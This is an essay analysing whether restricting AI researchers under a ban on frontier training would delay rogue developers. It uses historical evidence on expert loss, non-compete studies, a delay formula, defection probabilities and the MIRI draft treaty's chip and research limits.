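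The lag of several months suggests roughly what a rogue developer could have used in the summer of 2026. If research skill followed the pattern of AISI's short cyber tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, the developer would have had a model about as capable as the Claude that Anthropic was using that February. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's research at the time, and METR judged that model unable to do research in key areas. It would have been a very capable programming assistant for a team that already knew what it was doing. The inference is weak because open models often do worse on long tasks than on short ones, and because the rise to 26 per cent may be partly due to better tools and habits, as well as better models.

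Running the agents also takes compute. OpenAI's median researcher now uses more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices the company charges customers, and the top tenth by usage use more than $7,000. At the median rate, a hundred people working 250 days a year would use about $15 million worth. A developer running its own models would pay less than the list price, but it couldn't use those chips for experiments. A state could easily afford this. A small group hiding a few hundred chips would have to take some away from the training that the agents were supposed to help.

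The assistant's quality would also depend on when a ban started. If the ban stopped open-weight developers, a rogue developer would keep the models it had already downloaded but could expect no better ones from those developers. If lawful releases continued for another year first, and the lag stayed at four to eight months, the rogue developer could start with a better model than the Claude of August 2026.

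## What happens to research when experts are removed, held back or cut off?

Governments have often dismissed experts, stopped them from moving or cut them off from colleagues abroad, usually for reasons unrelated to containing a technology. Economists have used some of these episodes to measure what happened to research afterwards. Nearly all of this evidence is about people who worked openly, whereas a ban on frontier training would try to keep experts away from a project that might be hidden.

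To measure such a loss, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without it. A common method, difference in differences, compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar group that escaped:

effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

Here A₁ and A₂ are the affected group's average output before and after the event, and C₁ and C₂ are the comparison group's. If the affected group's average falls from ten papers a year to eight while the comparison group's rises from ten to eleven, the estimated effect is minus three papers a year. The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

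### The dismissals of 1933

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the removal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. By 1941 German and Austrian universities had dismissed 93 of their 535 chemistry professors and lecturers (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, 2013).

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissals with wartime bomb damage to universities. Some departments lost many scientists and others none, and bomb damage was similarly uneven. Losing a tenth of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output normally varies), and the loss was long-lasting. Losing a tenth of its physical capital cut output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

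Dismissing star scientists did much more harm, because stars attract other successful scientists. Moser and colleagues summarise related work by Waldinger, which traced the long decline to weaker hiring rather than to lower productivity among the colleagues left behind. Removing the stars from an established AI laboratory might therefore do the most damage several years later, when the laboratory struggled to recruit.

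Waldinger's comparison doesn't mean that a ban should control people rather than chips. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, note that his result fits generic laboratory equipment, which universities can easily replace. Developers can't easily replace large numbers of advanced chips, and a ban would make it harder. His finding about people seems to hold in a more recent war. Ganguli and Waldinger (2023), in *War and Science in Ukraine*, attribute the fall in Ukrainian research output mainly to the loss of people.

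### What the émigrés brought with them

The same dismissals are evidence of what a country gains when experts arrive, which is closer to what a rogue developer would want. Moser and colleagues found that 26 of the 93 chemists later worked in the United States, and that 13 of those took out American patents. They compared the 60 patent office technology classes containing those patents with 106 classes in which other German chemists held patents but no émigré did. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' classes relative to the others.

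The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. To address this, the economists also predicted the émigrés' fields from dismissed chemists' pre-1933 work, which American prospects could not have influenced. This method gives a larger effect, 71 per cent. The estimates shrink most when the economists allow for trends already under way in each class, so the true figure may be lower.

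Americans already working in these fields did not become more productive. The growth came from newcomers, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The émigrés' co-inventors became active mainly after 1940, and Moser and colleagues think this is because passing on the knowledge took time. The co-inventors' own collaborators also patented more, and kept doing so into the 1960s.

A few experts can therefore have a large effect on a country that takes them in, mostly by drawing other people into the work. This would help a state outside a ban, which could have defectors teach students, much more than it would help a small covert group. Even a state would have to wait for the students to learn.

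New arrivals don't always help their hosts. Moser and colleagues cite a study by Borjas and Doran, who found that American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians arrived, possibly because the two groups competed for limited journal space and jobs. Newcomers could also make existing staff at a rogue developer less productive if they had to share too few chips.

### When a leading scientist dies

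Dismissals and wars disrupt many things at once, so the effect of losing an expert is hard to isolate. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) uses a cleaner case, the sudden deaths of 112 eminent American life scientists between 1979 and 2003. All were 67 or younger and still active in research. The paper excludes deaths that colleagues could have foreseen, since they might have prepared for them.

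They then followed the dead scientists' co-authors at American medical schools, an average of 47 per star. They matched each co-author with a similar scientist who had worked with a surviving star and whose output had followed the same path until the co-author's star died. After the death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted publications fell by 5 to 8 per cent relative to the comparison group and did not recover.

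Azoulay and colleagues tested several explanations. A star might help co-authors by introducing them to funders, but those whose star was well connected at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, lost no more than others. Scientists who worked on topics close to the star's lost more than those who didn't, so the economists concluded that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas.

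The closest and most recent collaborators did only slightly worse than the other co-authors, a difference that could be chance. According to MIT News, collaborations under way at the time of death were not affected, and the decline appeared only several years later. This suggests that the co-authors' main loss was not practical skills, because losing those should have hurt their joint projects at once.

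This result is weaker evidence against the idea that a star carries irreplaceable tacit knowledge than it may seem. The co-authors were established faculty, mostly with their own research groups, and the study did not cover the students and technicians in the star's own laboratory, who would have relied most on the star's practical skill. The result is better evidence of what a rival laboratory loses when an outside source of ideas disappears. That loss would matter less to a developer following published methods, which needs fewer new ideas.

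### The boycott of German science

The First World War cut off scientists on each side from those on the other. Journals arrived late, and conferences admitted only one side or did not happen. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its wartime allies. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied the effects in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, using lists of the world's university scientists and papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930.

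The share of citations that went to recent research from the other side in the war fell by about 85 per cent, relative to citations of research from home. Scientists probably didn't know about the newer work, because they kept citing the other side's pre-war research about as much as before. If they had been refusing to cite the enemy out of patriotism, they would likely have cited that older research less too.

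The economists then compared fields that had depended on the best foreign research with fields that had depended on the best research at home. American biochemists, for example, had relied on work from the other side, while American biologists had not. After 1914 the biochemists published about 30 per cent fewer papers than the comparison predicted. Scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 per cent. In absolute terms, output fell 5 to 15 times as much for the more productive scientists as for the less productive ones.

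The war itself might have held some fields back more than others. The economists checked thousands of obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died at a higher rate. Their results also held when they left out chemists, who had done the most weapons work.

A rule about where AI experts may work would isolate researchers less severely than the boycott did, because they could still read the published literature. The boycott is more like a ban that also restricts publication, as some treaty proposals would. Even the boycott's measured loss was in new research, and a follower can make a lot of progress with old results. Britain still tested a bomb six years after the United States cut it off from its nuclear work in 1946.

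### The killing of Iranian scientists

Iran is the only case here in which a foreign government removed experts to slow a secret weapons effort. Killing experts is much harsher than any employment rule, so the delay it caused might be close to the most that removing named people can achieve in an existing programme.

The campaign against Iran's nuclear scientists began well before the recent wars, and assassins killed several of them between 2010 and 2012. The National (2025) reports that in 2015 Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, and Abbas Milani, a historian of Iran, called the killings deeply counterproductive, arguing that they had damaged the international scientific cooperation needed to reduce nuclear risks. They were more concerned with this damage than with how long the killings had delayed Iran's nuclear program.

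Killing the scientists did not stop Iran's enrichment programme. According to the nuclear analyst David Albright, quoted in Iran International's *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war* (2026), Iran had about 22,000 centrifuges by June 2025 and was enriching uranium up to 60 per cent. Enrichment might have grown faster if the scientists had lived, but there is no good way to tell, because sanctions and diplomacy were also affecting the programme in those years.

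In June 2025 Israel killed many more Iranian nuclear scientists at once, almost 20 according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* describes how Israel struck many of them in their homes at the same moment, bombed two universities with links to the programme and hit a building that may have held a copy of its archive. Israel also used social media to threaten any scientist who resumed weapons work. It was trying to destroy explicit knowledge, tacit knowledge and the willingness to use either.

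Israel's ambassador to France said the killings had set Iran's nuclear programme back "by quite a number of years", Dawn reported. JINSA, an American think tank that supports Israel's security, quotes a military spokesman who said most of the leading scientists had been over 60 and had no substitutes. Outside analysts were more doubtful. Those cited by Dawn thought other Iranian scientists could take over, and an expert quoted in RUSI's *Can Iran still build nuclear weapons after the US bombing?* (2025) said assassinations would not destroy knowledge built up over decades. Experts who spoke to Fox News thought Iran could fill the posts but would find the experience harder to replace.

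Later events favour the doubters, though not decisively. In a second war, from late February to early April 2026, Israel bombed a hidden site east of Tehran. Its military said a group of scientists there had been working on a critical part of a weapon, according to Newsbeast's *Πόσες πυρηνικές εγκαταστάσεις του Ιράν καταστράφηκαν μέχρι στιγμής*, a Greek report on the Institute's analysis. If that is right, Iran had assembled a team within about eight months of losing its senior people. But the claim comes from the attacker, and outsiders don't know how good the team was.

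Israel also started killing more junior people. Salem and Shalev (2026), in *Before winding down the war, US and Israel are determined to wipe*, describe the funeral of Mohammad Reza Kia, whose public record consisted of a few research papers and several years as a doctoral student. An Israeli security source told them that the targets ran "from the knowledge base to the production floor". Israel would have had less reason to do this if it had believed that the first 20 deaths had crippled the programme for years.

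Estimates of the total delay don't separate the effect of killing scientists from the effect of destroying equipment. Albright thought that before June 2025 Iran could have built a bomb within months, and that after the strikes it would need at least a year to try, with much less chance of success. But the bombing had also destroyed most of the centrifuges and about ten sites related to weapons. American intelligence agencies reportedly judged that the 2026 strikes had made little difference to the time Iran would need, which Albright found hard to reconcile with the visible damage. In November 2026 the Israeli nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai told Cohen (2026, *The threat from Isfahan*) that the strikes had caused a significant delay but that Iran still had what it needed to rebuild.

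### Non-compete clauses

Laws on non-compete clauses resemble a restriction on AI experts more closely. These clauses in employment contracts stop people from joining or founding a competing firm. American states differ in how readily their courts enforce them, and the rules change, usually because of a judge's ruling. Economists can therefore compare a state that has just begun enforcing the clauses more strictly with states that have not.

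Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, studied every change in US states' noncompete laws between 1991 and 2014. They counted patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. An average-sized increase in enforceability reduced a state's patents by 16 to 18 per cent, and the effect lasted at least ten years. Firms invested more in research when they could hold on to their staff, but they still patented less.

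Greater secrecy about inventions does not seem to explain the drop in patents. Johnson and colleagues found no increase in firms' reported use of trade secrets, and patents fell even in the drug industry, where firms patent almost everything. The law also reduced patents most in the technologies where it reduced job moves most. Patents that built on other firms' work fell about twice as much as those that didn't, as one would expect if employees who changed jobs had been carrying knowledge between firms.

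Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, also studied changes in state law and got similar results. In a later article about the work, they report that corporate patenting fell by about 14 per cent within five years of a typical tightening. The share of inventors who changed employer fell by 31 per cent, and by 64 per cent at firms with venture capital. Patenting fell by 32 per cent in young fields such as modern software, compared with about 13 per cent in older ones. Johnson and colleagues found that fewer new businesses formed, while Reinmuth and Rockall found little change.

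Both studies support the assumption that know-how spreads more slowly when people can't change jobs freely. But with a mild restriction that cuts moves by 31 per cent, more than two thirds of the usual moves still happen, and a rogue developer might need only one or two. Criminal penalties and close monitoring would presumably prevent more moves than a contract that an employer has to enforce in court, but these studies don't show how many more.

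A ban that restricted everyone with frontier experience would also slow lawful work by people who had moved on to safety research or smaller models. Young fields seem to lose the most from such restrictions, which is an argument for restricting the help experts give to prohibited projects instead of their job moves in general.

### Controls on AI staff today

Some AI laboratories already impose something like a non-compete, such as Google DeepMind's paid waiting periods. California courts almost never enforce non-competes, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based there, can't rely on them. Neither study of state law separates AI laboratories from other employers, and Johnson and colleagues' data end in 2014, so we can still only guess how these waiting periods affect research.

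In May 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that China now required leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before going abroad. The Straits Times carried the report as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The people affected include researchers, executives and start-up founders. Officials choose them by their importance to the country, not just by rank or employer, so at least one government thinks it can identify the individuals who hold key knowledge. Nobody outside the government seems to know how many people it has chosen.

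China tightened its travel restrictions on AI staff in stages, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. Some engineers already had to report their travel plans, and in March 2025 the authorities had reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States. The stated concerns included data leaks and the poaching of staff.

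On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need a licence to let any foreign person, anywhere, use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and barred its own foreign employees from them. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation. Homeland Security News Wire's commentary *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that the settlement covered only those two models, so the government could restrict others in the same way.

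Anthropic's foreign staff kept their jobs and colleagues but lost two of their best tools for 18 days. The order was a small test of how much researchers now depend on AI systems for know-how, and Anthropic could in principle compare the work of its foreign and American employees during that time. The commentary doesn't include such a comparison, and so short an interruption might not reveal much, especially since staff could presumably still use older models.

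### Side effects on recruitment

Reports on the Chinese and American measures describe risks to recruitment but include no measurements. The Straits Times warns that travel limits may make it harder for Chinese firms to hire and keep people, and that engineers with international ambitions may have to decide earlier in their careers whether to leave. In the United States, officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models at American laboratories until the industry objected, and the June order revived the worry. A separate presidential memorandum had directed agencies to offer laboratories help vetting their staff, and the commentary argues that this is better than excluding foreigners.

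Older evidence suggests that restricted workers also earn less. *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* (Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz, 2025) found that stricter enforcement of non-competes reduced earnings and job moves, even for some workers across state borders. A ban could include compensation for lost pay, as DeepMind provides, but paying several hundred people frontier salaries would be expensive.

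Early departure would be a more serious problem for a ban than for an ordinary employer. An engineer who expected to be put on an official list in a year might first move to a country outside the ban, so announcing restrictions long in advance could help the projects they were supposed to slow. Governments would therefore have an incentive to apply the rules suddenly, or to make lawful work attractive enough that people stayed.

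### From open research to a hidden project

If research output falls by a fraction f, a piece of work that would have taken 12 months takes 12/(1 − f) months. On this basis, the measured losses look like this:

| People affected | Fall in output | Time for 12 months' work |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authors of a star who died | 5–8% | About 13 months |
| Inventors in states that tightened non-competes (Johnson and colleagues) | 16–18% | 14 to 15 months |
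| American biochemists after 1914 | About 30% | 17 months |
| Inventors in young fields after non-competes tightened (Reinmuth and Rockall) | 32% | Nearly 18 months |

These conversions assume that papers and patents measure a project's pace, which is doubtful. They record new findings, but most of a rogue developer's difficulties would be practical problems that rarely lead to a paper.

The people in the table also had working institutions around them, whereas a new covert team may have no one who has ever managed a large training run. Below some minimum level of experience, such a team could waste its chips on failed runs and never finish, rather than just progress more slowly. A single experienced recruit might be enough to make the project viable. Studies of established researchers can't show what that minimum is. If it is low, a restriction that stops nine experts out of ten could still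 fail, because the tenth would supply most of what the developer needed.

Restrictions could also take effect too slowly. Several of these losses took years to appear, and a covert training project might last only one or two. To slow such a project, restrictions would have to deny it people who could solve its immediate problems.

Secrecy made learning harder at the Soviet anthrax plant, and it would slow a hidden project somewhat even without the ban. The project's staff would be cut off from colleagues elsewhere, much as scientists were after 1914, but they could still read everything that other people published.

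## How much delay could control over a few hundred people buy?

The most detailed plan for restricting AI researchers is a draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt frontier development, possibly for decades, because they think AI much smarter than people could lead to human extinction. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and allow clusters of more than 16 H100s only in monitored facilities. Analysts use the H100, an Nvidia chip, as a unit for comparing other chips, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

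### The case for restricting researchers

The MIRI team would restrict research as well as chips, because a limit on chips gets weaker as methods improve. They assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Each year, inspectors would then have to look for clusters a third the size of those they looked for the year before, and eventually they would have to monitor home computers. A single discovery can also produce roughly two years of progress at once. The team cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

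The draft forbids research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also forbids research on spreading training across many unmonitored sites and on designing better AI chips. Members could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited work. Governments would interview people who had worked in the field, track their employment and place auditors in former AI companies.

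These rules would reach far more than a few hundred people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the critical group numbers in the hundreds. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute". Scher's team thinks it is feasible to track a large share of the top researchers.

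Scher's (2026) follow-up on enforcement, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, gives what is probably the best reason not to rely on chip controls alone. About half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small, so governments would have to find the researchers instead. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes enough chips to attract attention. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

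### The case for counting chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, sets out the case for controlling compute. A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, and only a few companies can make the best ones.

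Talent is much harder to measure. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and vary between fields. Sastry and colleagues also think that privacy and freedom of association rightly limit what governments may do to people. They see experts more as people who can restrain their employers. Google's staff did this when their protests led the company to drop a military contract.

Like uranium, chips take a lot of money and rare equipment to produce, and governments can keep accounts of where they go. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because a single company carries out some steps in chipmaking, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (a club of exporting countries) controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But chips aren't radioactive, so border guards can't detect them in the same way.

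The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest for the finished product. Someone who steals a bomb design still has to get the uranium, but someone who downloads a model's weights benefits from all the compute that went into training it. Physics also fixes roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, while the compute needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling. Chip ageing helps a ban slightly, since an AI chip is typically useful for only a few years and enriched uranium keeps indefinitely.

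Sastry and colleagues accept that better methods and cheaper chips will gradually weaken these controls, so they would mostly delay progress rather than prevent it. They expect the most capable models to keep needing huge amounts of compute, which means regulators could still find the leading developers. That helps a ban less, because a ban prohibits a fixed level of capability and has to keep stopping people from reaching it as it gets cheaper.

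Later writers have found more problems. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that rules based on the size of pretraining runs will miss gains from other sources, such as reasoning models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes a similar point about distillation and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so 1 per cent is 4 × 10²². Counting operations alone, 16 H100s could do that in about a month without breaking MIRI's limit on cluster size. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) identifies detecting hidden chips as the part of enforcement most likely to fail as thresholds drop.

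Compute thresholds also cover more developers over time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A rule that at first covers a few known companies could soon cover a whole industry, and the number of people with relevant experience would presumably grow too.

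### If the know-how is already out

Another view is that the restrictions would come too late. Altman's remark that many thousands of people could do the work supports this, as do the careers of DeepSeek's engineers, most of whom had never worked or studied outside China. Even MIRI's team admits that restricting research is hard when the know-how is already spread across private companies. If all those companies already have it, it would be better to control chips, since Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

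Know-how can be "out" in several senses, however. No one government can control know-how that ten companies and some universities share, but a new team in a country without a frontier laboratory might still lack it. The three camps therefore disagree mainly about how much worse a team would do without experienced people, and a simple calculation shows how much the possible delay depends on the answer.

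### Turning lost efficiency into time

Suppose that a project without the right people needs k times as much compute to train the same model. Suppose also that its effective compute, meaning its chips multiplied by what it gets out of each operation, grows by a factor of g every year. After t years it has gᵗ times what it started with, so it makes up for the missing know-how when gᵗ = k. The delay in years is

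t = ln k / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. The values of k and g below are illustrations, not measurements.

| Extra compute needed without the know-how | g = 5 | g = 3 | g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.0 years | 1.5 years | 4.0 years |
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 30 times | 2.1 years | 3.1 years | 8.4 years |

The closest thing to evidence for k is Cottier's estimate that about five times the budget would have let four people with modest experience replicate GPT-3 in 2022. A k of ten is a round number for a larger and more difficult project.

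The growth rate matters at least as much. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If its methods also improved threefold a year, its effective compute grew about twelvefold a year, and a developer growing that fast would make up a tenfold handicap in 11 months. A project that could get no more chips could grow only by improving its methods. If those improved 1.5-fold a year, it would need 5.7 years to make up the same handicap. Control over people would therefore cause the longest delay when governments also cap chips.

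Restricting research could also lengthen the delay by slowing the improvement of methods (g), since a rogue developer uses other people's improvements. This is closer to MIRI's main argument than depriving a project of staff. If effort fell to a tenth, which is Scher's more cautious guess, and progress slowed in proportion, methods would improve by about 12 per cent a year. With no new chips, a project would then need about 21 years to make up a tenfold handicap. Nobody knows whether progress slows in proportion to effort, so the 21-year figure mainly illustrates how sensitive the delay is to g.

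The formula can also overstate the delay, because it assumes that the project starts with just enough chips for a skilled team. A project with four times as many would have to make up only a factor of 2.5, which takes 10 months at g = 3, and one with ten times as many would lose no time. The nuclear programmes had the opposite problem, because slow production of fissile material hid any delay that the designers caused.

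If the project's handicap halves every year as its staff gain experience, the delay becomes ln k / ln(2g), which at k = 10 and g = 1.5 is 2.1 years instead of 5.7. A team with plenty of chips could well learn that fast, given that DeepSeek released V3 less than two years after its founding, but a group with too few chips to practise on probably couldn't. The formula also doesn't apply to a team too inexperienced to finish a training run.

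### How many people would defect

Suppose 300 people hold the know-how and each has a 1 per cent chance of defecting in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one defects is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

On average three people defect each year, but the chance of five or more is only about 18 per cent. Other assumptions give very different results:

| People with the know-how | Each person's yearly chance of defecting | At least one defector | Five or more |
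|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.1% | 26% | Almost none |
| 300 | 1% | 95% | 18% |
| 525 (including people who have left the work) | 1% | Over 99% | 60% |
| 1,480 (if ten developers resemble DeepSeek) | 0.1% | 77% | 2% |
| 1,480 | 1% | Almost certain | Over 99% |

If one person can pass on what a project needs, a ban on a few hundred people will probably fail within a year or two. One person could probably pass on the necessary trade secrets without leaving home. If the project needs a working team, the ban is more likely to work, but only for a while. If each of 300 people has a 1 per cent chance of defecting each year, the chance that at least five have defected is 71 per cent after two years and more than 99 per cent after five. These figures also assume that all the defectors join the same project.

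Nobody seems to have measured a defection rate for AI researchers. The feared exodus of Soviet weapons scientists never happened, perhaps partly because the International Science and Technology Center opened in 1994 to keep them in peaceful work. The rate for AI could be well under 1 per cent if former researchers have good jobs, or well above it if they think the ban is wrong.

Defections would not be independent either, because colleagues talk to each other and may share the same grievance. Suppose the 300 work in 30 teams of ten, and each team has a 1 per cent chance a year of leaving together. The average number of defectors is still three a year, but the chance of any defection falls to 26 per cent. When a team does defect, the rogue developer gets ten people who already know how to work together, which is much more useful than getting ten strangers. Correlation therefore makes a disastrous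 leak more likely, even though it makes a small one less likely.

A state could pick 30 experts whose skills fit together and make each a generous offer. If each independently had a 30 per cent chance of accepting, the chance of getting at least five would be 97 per cent. States have recruited foreign experts before. After the Second World War the United States hired German rocket engineers through a secret programme, Operation Paperclip, and in 1992 it offered visas to up to 750 scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. A ban could make such recruitment riskier. Scher suggests that police could pose as recruiters, so that experts could never be sure an illegal offer was real.

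### Chips outside the leading laboratories

A recruit is useful only to a project that has chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. With an estimated 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, that would leave at least 8 million in use elsewhere, compared with the roughly 1.7 million that OpenAI had.

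Most of the chips elsewhere have lawful owners who use them for other work, such as selecting posts and advertisements, serving cloud customers or running smaller companies' models. But a rogue developer might need only a tiny fraction. If 0.1 per cent of those 8 million were diverted to one project, it would have 8,000 chips. MIRI's team assumes that each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. At that speed, the 8,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in under five months. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch's data trained with more than that.

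Scher and colleagues also estimate how easily governments could find clusters of different sizes. Combining their judgements with the same chip speed gives a rough idea of what a hidden project could do:

| H100-equivalents | How hard the cluster is to find | Operations in about four months |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult | 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 10²⁶ |
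| 100,000 | Easy | 10²⁷ |

If a project lacked the know-how and so needed ten times the compute, it would have to move down a row in the table, to a cluster ten times larger, to train the same model in the same time. Inspectors might miss the smaller cluster but would have a fair chance of finding the larger one. The project could instead keep the small cluster and run it for more than three years. Either way, it would need more chips or time for experiments, which use most of the compute at the companies that have disclosed their spending.

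The share of chips outside the leading laboratories may shrink. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. In Epoch's illustration, Anthropic and OpenAI together go from 20 per cent of the total to about 80 per cent within five years. More of the world's chips would then belong to owners whom governments already know. The number of chips elsewhere would still rise, because the total would be growing so fast.

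### What the restrictions would do to each rogue developer

The same formula gives rough delays for the four kinds of rogue developer, based on guesses about each one's staff and access to chips.

| Rogue developer | k | g | Delay if the team doesn't learn | Delay if its handicap halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State outside the ban | 2 to 10 | 3 | 0.6 to 2.1 years | 0.4 to 1.3 years |
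| Covert project in a member state | 2 to 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 to 5.7 years | 0.6 to 2.1 years |
| Defecting firm | 1 | Any | None | None |
| Small group | 30 | 1.5 | 8.4 years | 3.1 years |

A state outside the ban may already have the people it needs. MIRI's team thinks that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer might need a couple of years. Those lags would exist without new restrictions on experts. Keeping members' experts away from a state outside the ban might add a few months if it has good laboratories, and perhaps a year or so if it is weaker. Refusing to sell the state chips would add more, because that lowers g.

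The government of a member state can assign its own specialists to a covert project, so it doesn't need defectors. In the United States or China, restrictions on experts would cause almost no shortage of skill. A member with no frontier laboratory would have more trouble, and a delay of one to two years seems plausible. In both cases, watching the experts might do more to expose the project than to slow it.

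A defecting firm already has the know-how, so ln k is zero and there is no delay, whatever the value of g. But its staff could report it, and the leakage calculation also applies to whistleblowers. If 148 people worked on the secret project, as many as DeepSeek credited with research and engineering on V3, and each had a 1 per cent yearly chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report in a year would be 77 per cent. The firm would choose people it trusted, which would lower the chance. To raise it, the draft treaty would cancel confidentiality agreements that cover such reports and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher also points to a reward scheme at the US financial regulator that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

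The estimated delay is longest for the small group, but that estimate is also the least reliable. One experienced recruit or a good AI assistant might cut the group's handicap from 30 to 5, which would reduce the delay, assuming no learning, from 8.4 years to 4. A lack of chips would probably stop the group first. With 100 H100s and a handicap of 30, a run that a skilled team could finish in four months would take nearly ten years. So the restriction most delays the developer least likely to succeed anyway. The greater danger from such groups is that one of them finds a method needing far less compute, which would undermine the whole ban.

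### Time to notice

MacKenzie and Spinardi valued delay because it gave others a chance to notice a forbidden programme and respond. The delays in the table can be judged by how much they improve that chance. Suppose inspectors and spies have a 30 per cent chance each year of finding a covert project. They would find a one-year project in time 30 per cent of the time, but 66 per cent of the time if missing know-how stretched it to three years. Delay is much less useful to governments that aren't looking hard. With a 5 per cent yearly chance, the same two extra years would raise their odds only from 5 to 14 per cent.

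An AI project is probably harder to spot than a nuclear one. Scher notes that its only conspicuous physical inputs are chips and data centres, and that research needs relatively few of them. A country secretly enriching uranium has to build a plant and run it for a long time, while a covert AI project might use existing chips. MIRI's team shares this worry. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments destroyed existing chips and the factories that make them, but the team would keep both so that people could go on using today's AI.

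Governments must also be able to act on what they find. Under the draft treaty, a country has 24 hours to admit inspectors once the Executive Council calls for an inspection. But the council decides by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Each would run its own intelligence effort as a check, and the treaty allows members to sabotage or attack a project as a last resort. A government might not be willing to do that to another nuclear power within the extra year or two.

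### What the restrictions would cost

The restrictions would also have drawbacks, some of which would shorten the delay. Most directly, key people might leave before the ban began. If 5 per cent of 300 key holders moved abroad after hearing about the plan, the ban would lose 15 people before it started, as many as it would lose in five years at 1 per cent a year. Good pay might keep them at home. Paying 300 people $10 million a year each would cost $3 billion a year, about 6 per cent of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. That is a lot for a treaty body but not for governments that think the stakes are as high as MIRI does. Most researchers would presumably accept less, especially if nobody else could lawfully employ them to do the same work.

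Watching more people would reduce the chance of missing somebody but would also put more innocent people under suspicion. Scher lists lie detectors as an option but acknowledges that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. Suppose officials screened 5,000 people, ten of whom were breaking the rules, with a test that caught 80 per cent of violators and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of everyone else. The test would flag eight violators and about 250 innocent people. Investigating them all would take time and might push some of them to leave.

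Banning the publication of AI research would deprive a rogue developer of new ideas, but it would also deprive inspectors of evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency reads published science for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and Scher suggests doing the same for AI. If publishing were a crime, inspectors would learn less from a country's papers about what its scientists were working on, and a covert team would no longer stand out by not publishing.

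The harm to safety research is harder to estimate. The halt is meant to give researchers time to learn how to make advanced AI safe, but the treaty would restrict many of the people best placed to do that work. Safety and capabilities research also overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it more capable too. Regulators would have to decide which experiments to permit, and cautious researchers might avoid the borderline ones.

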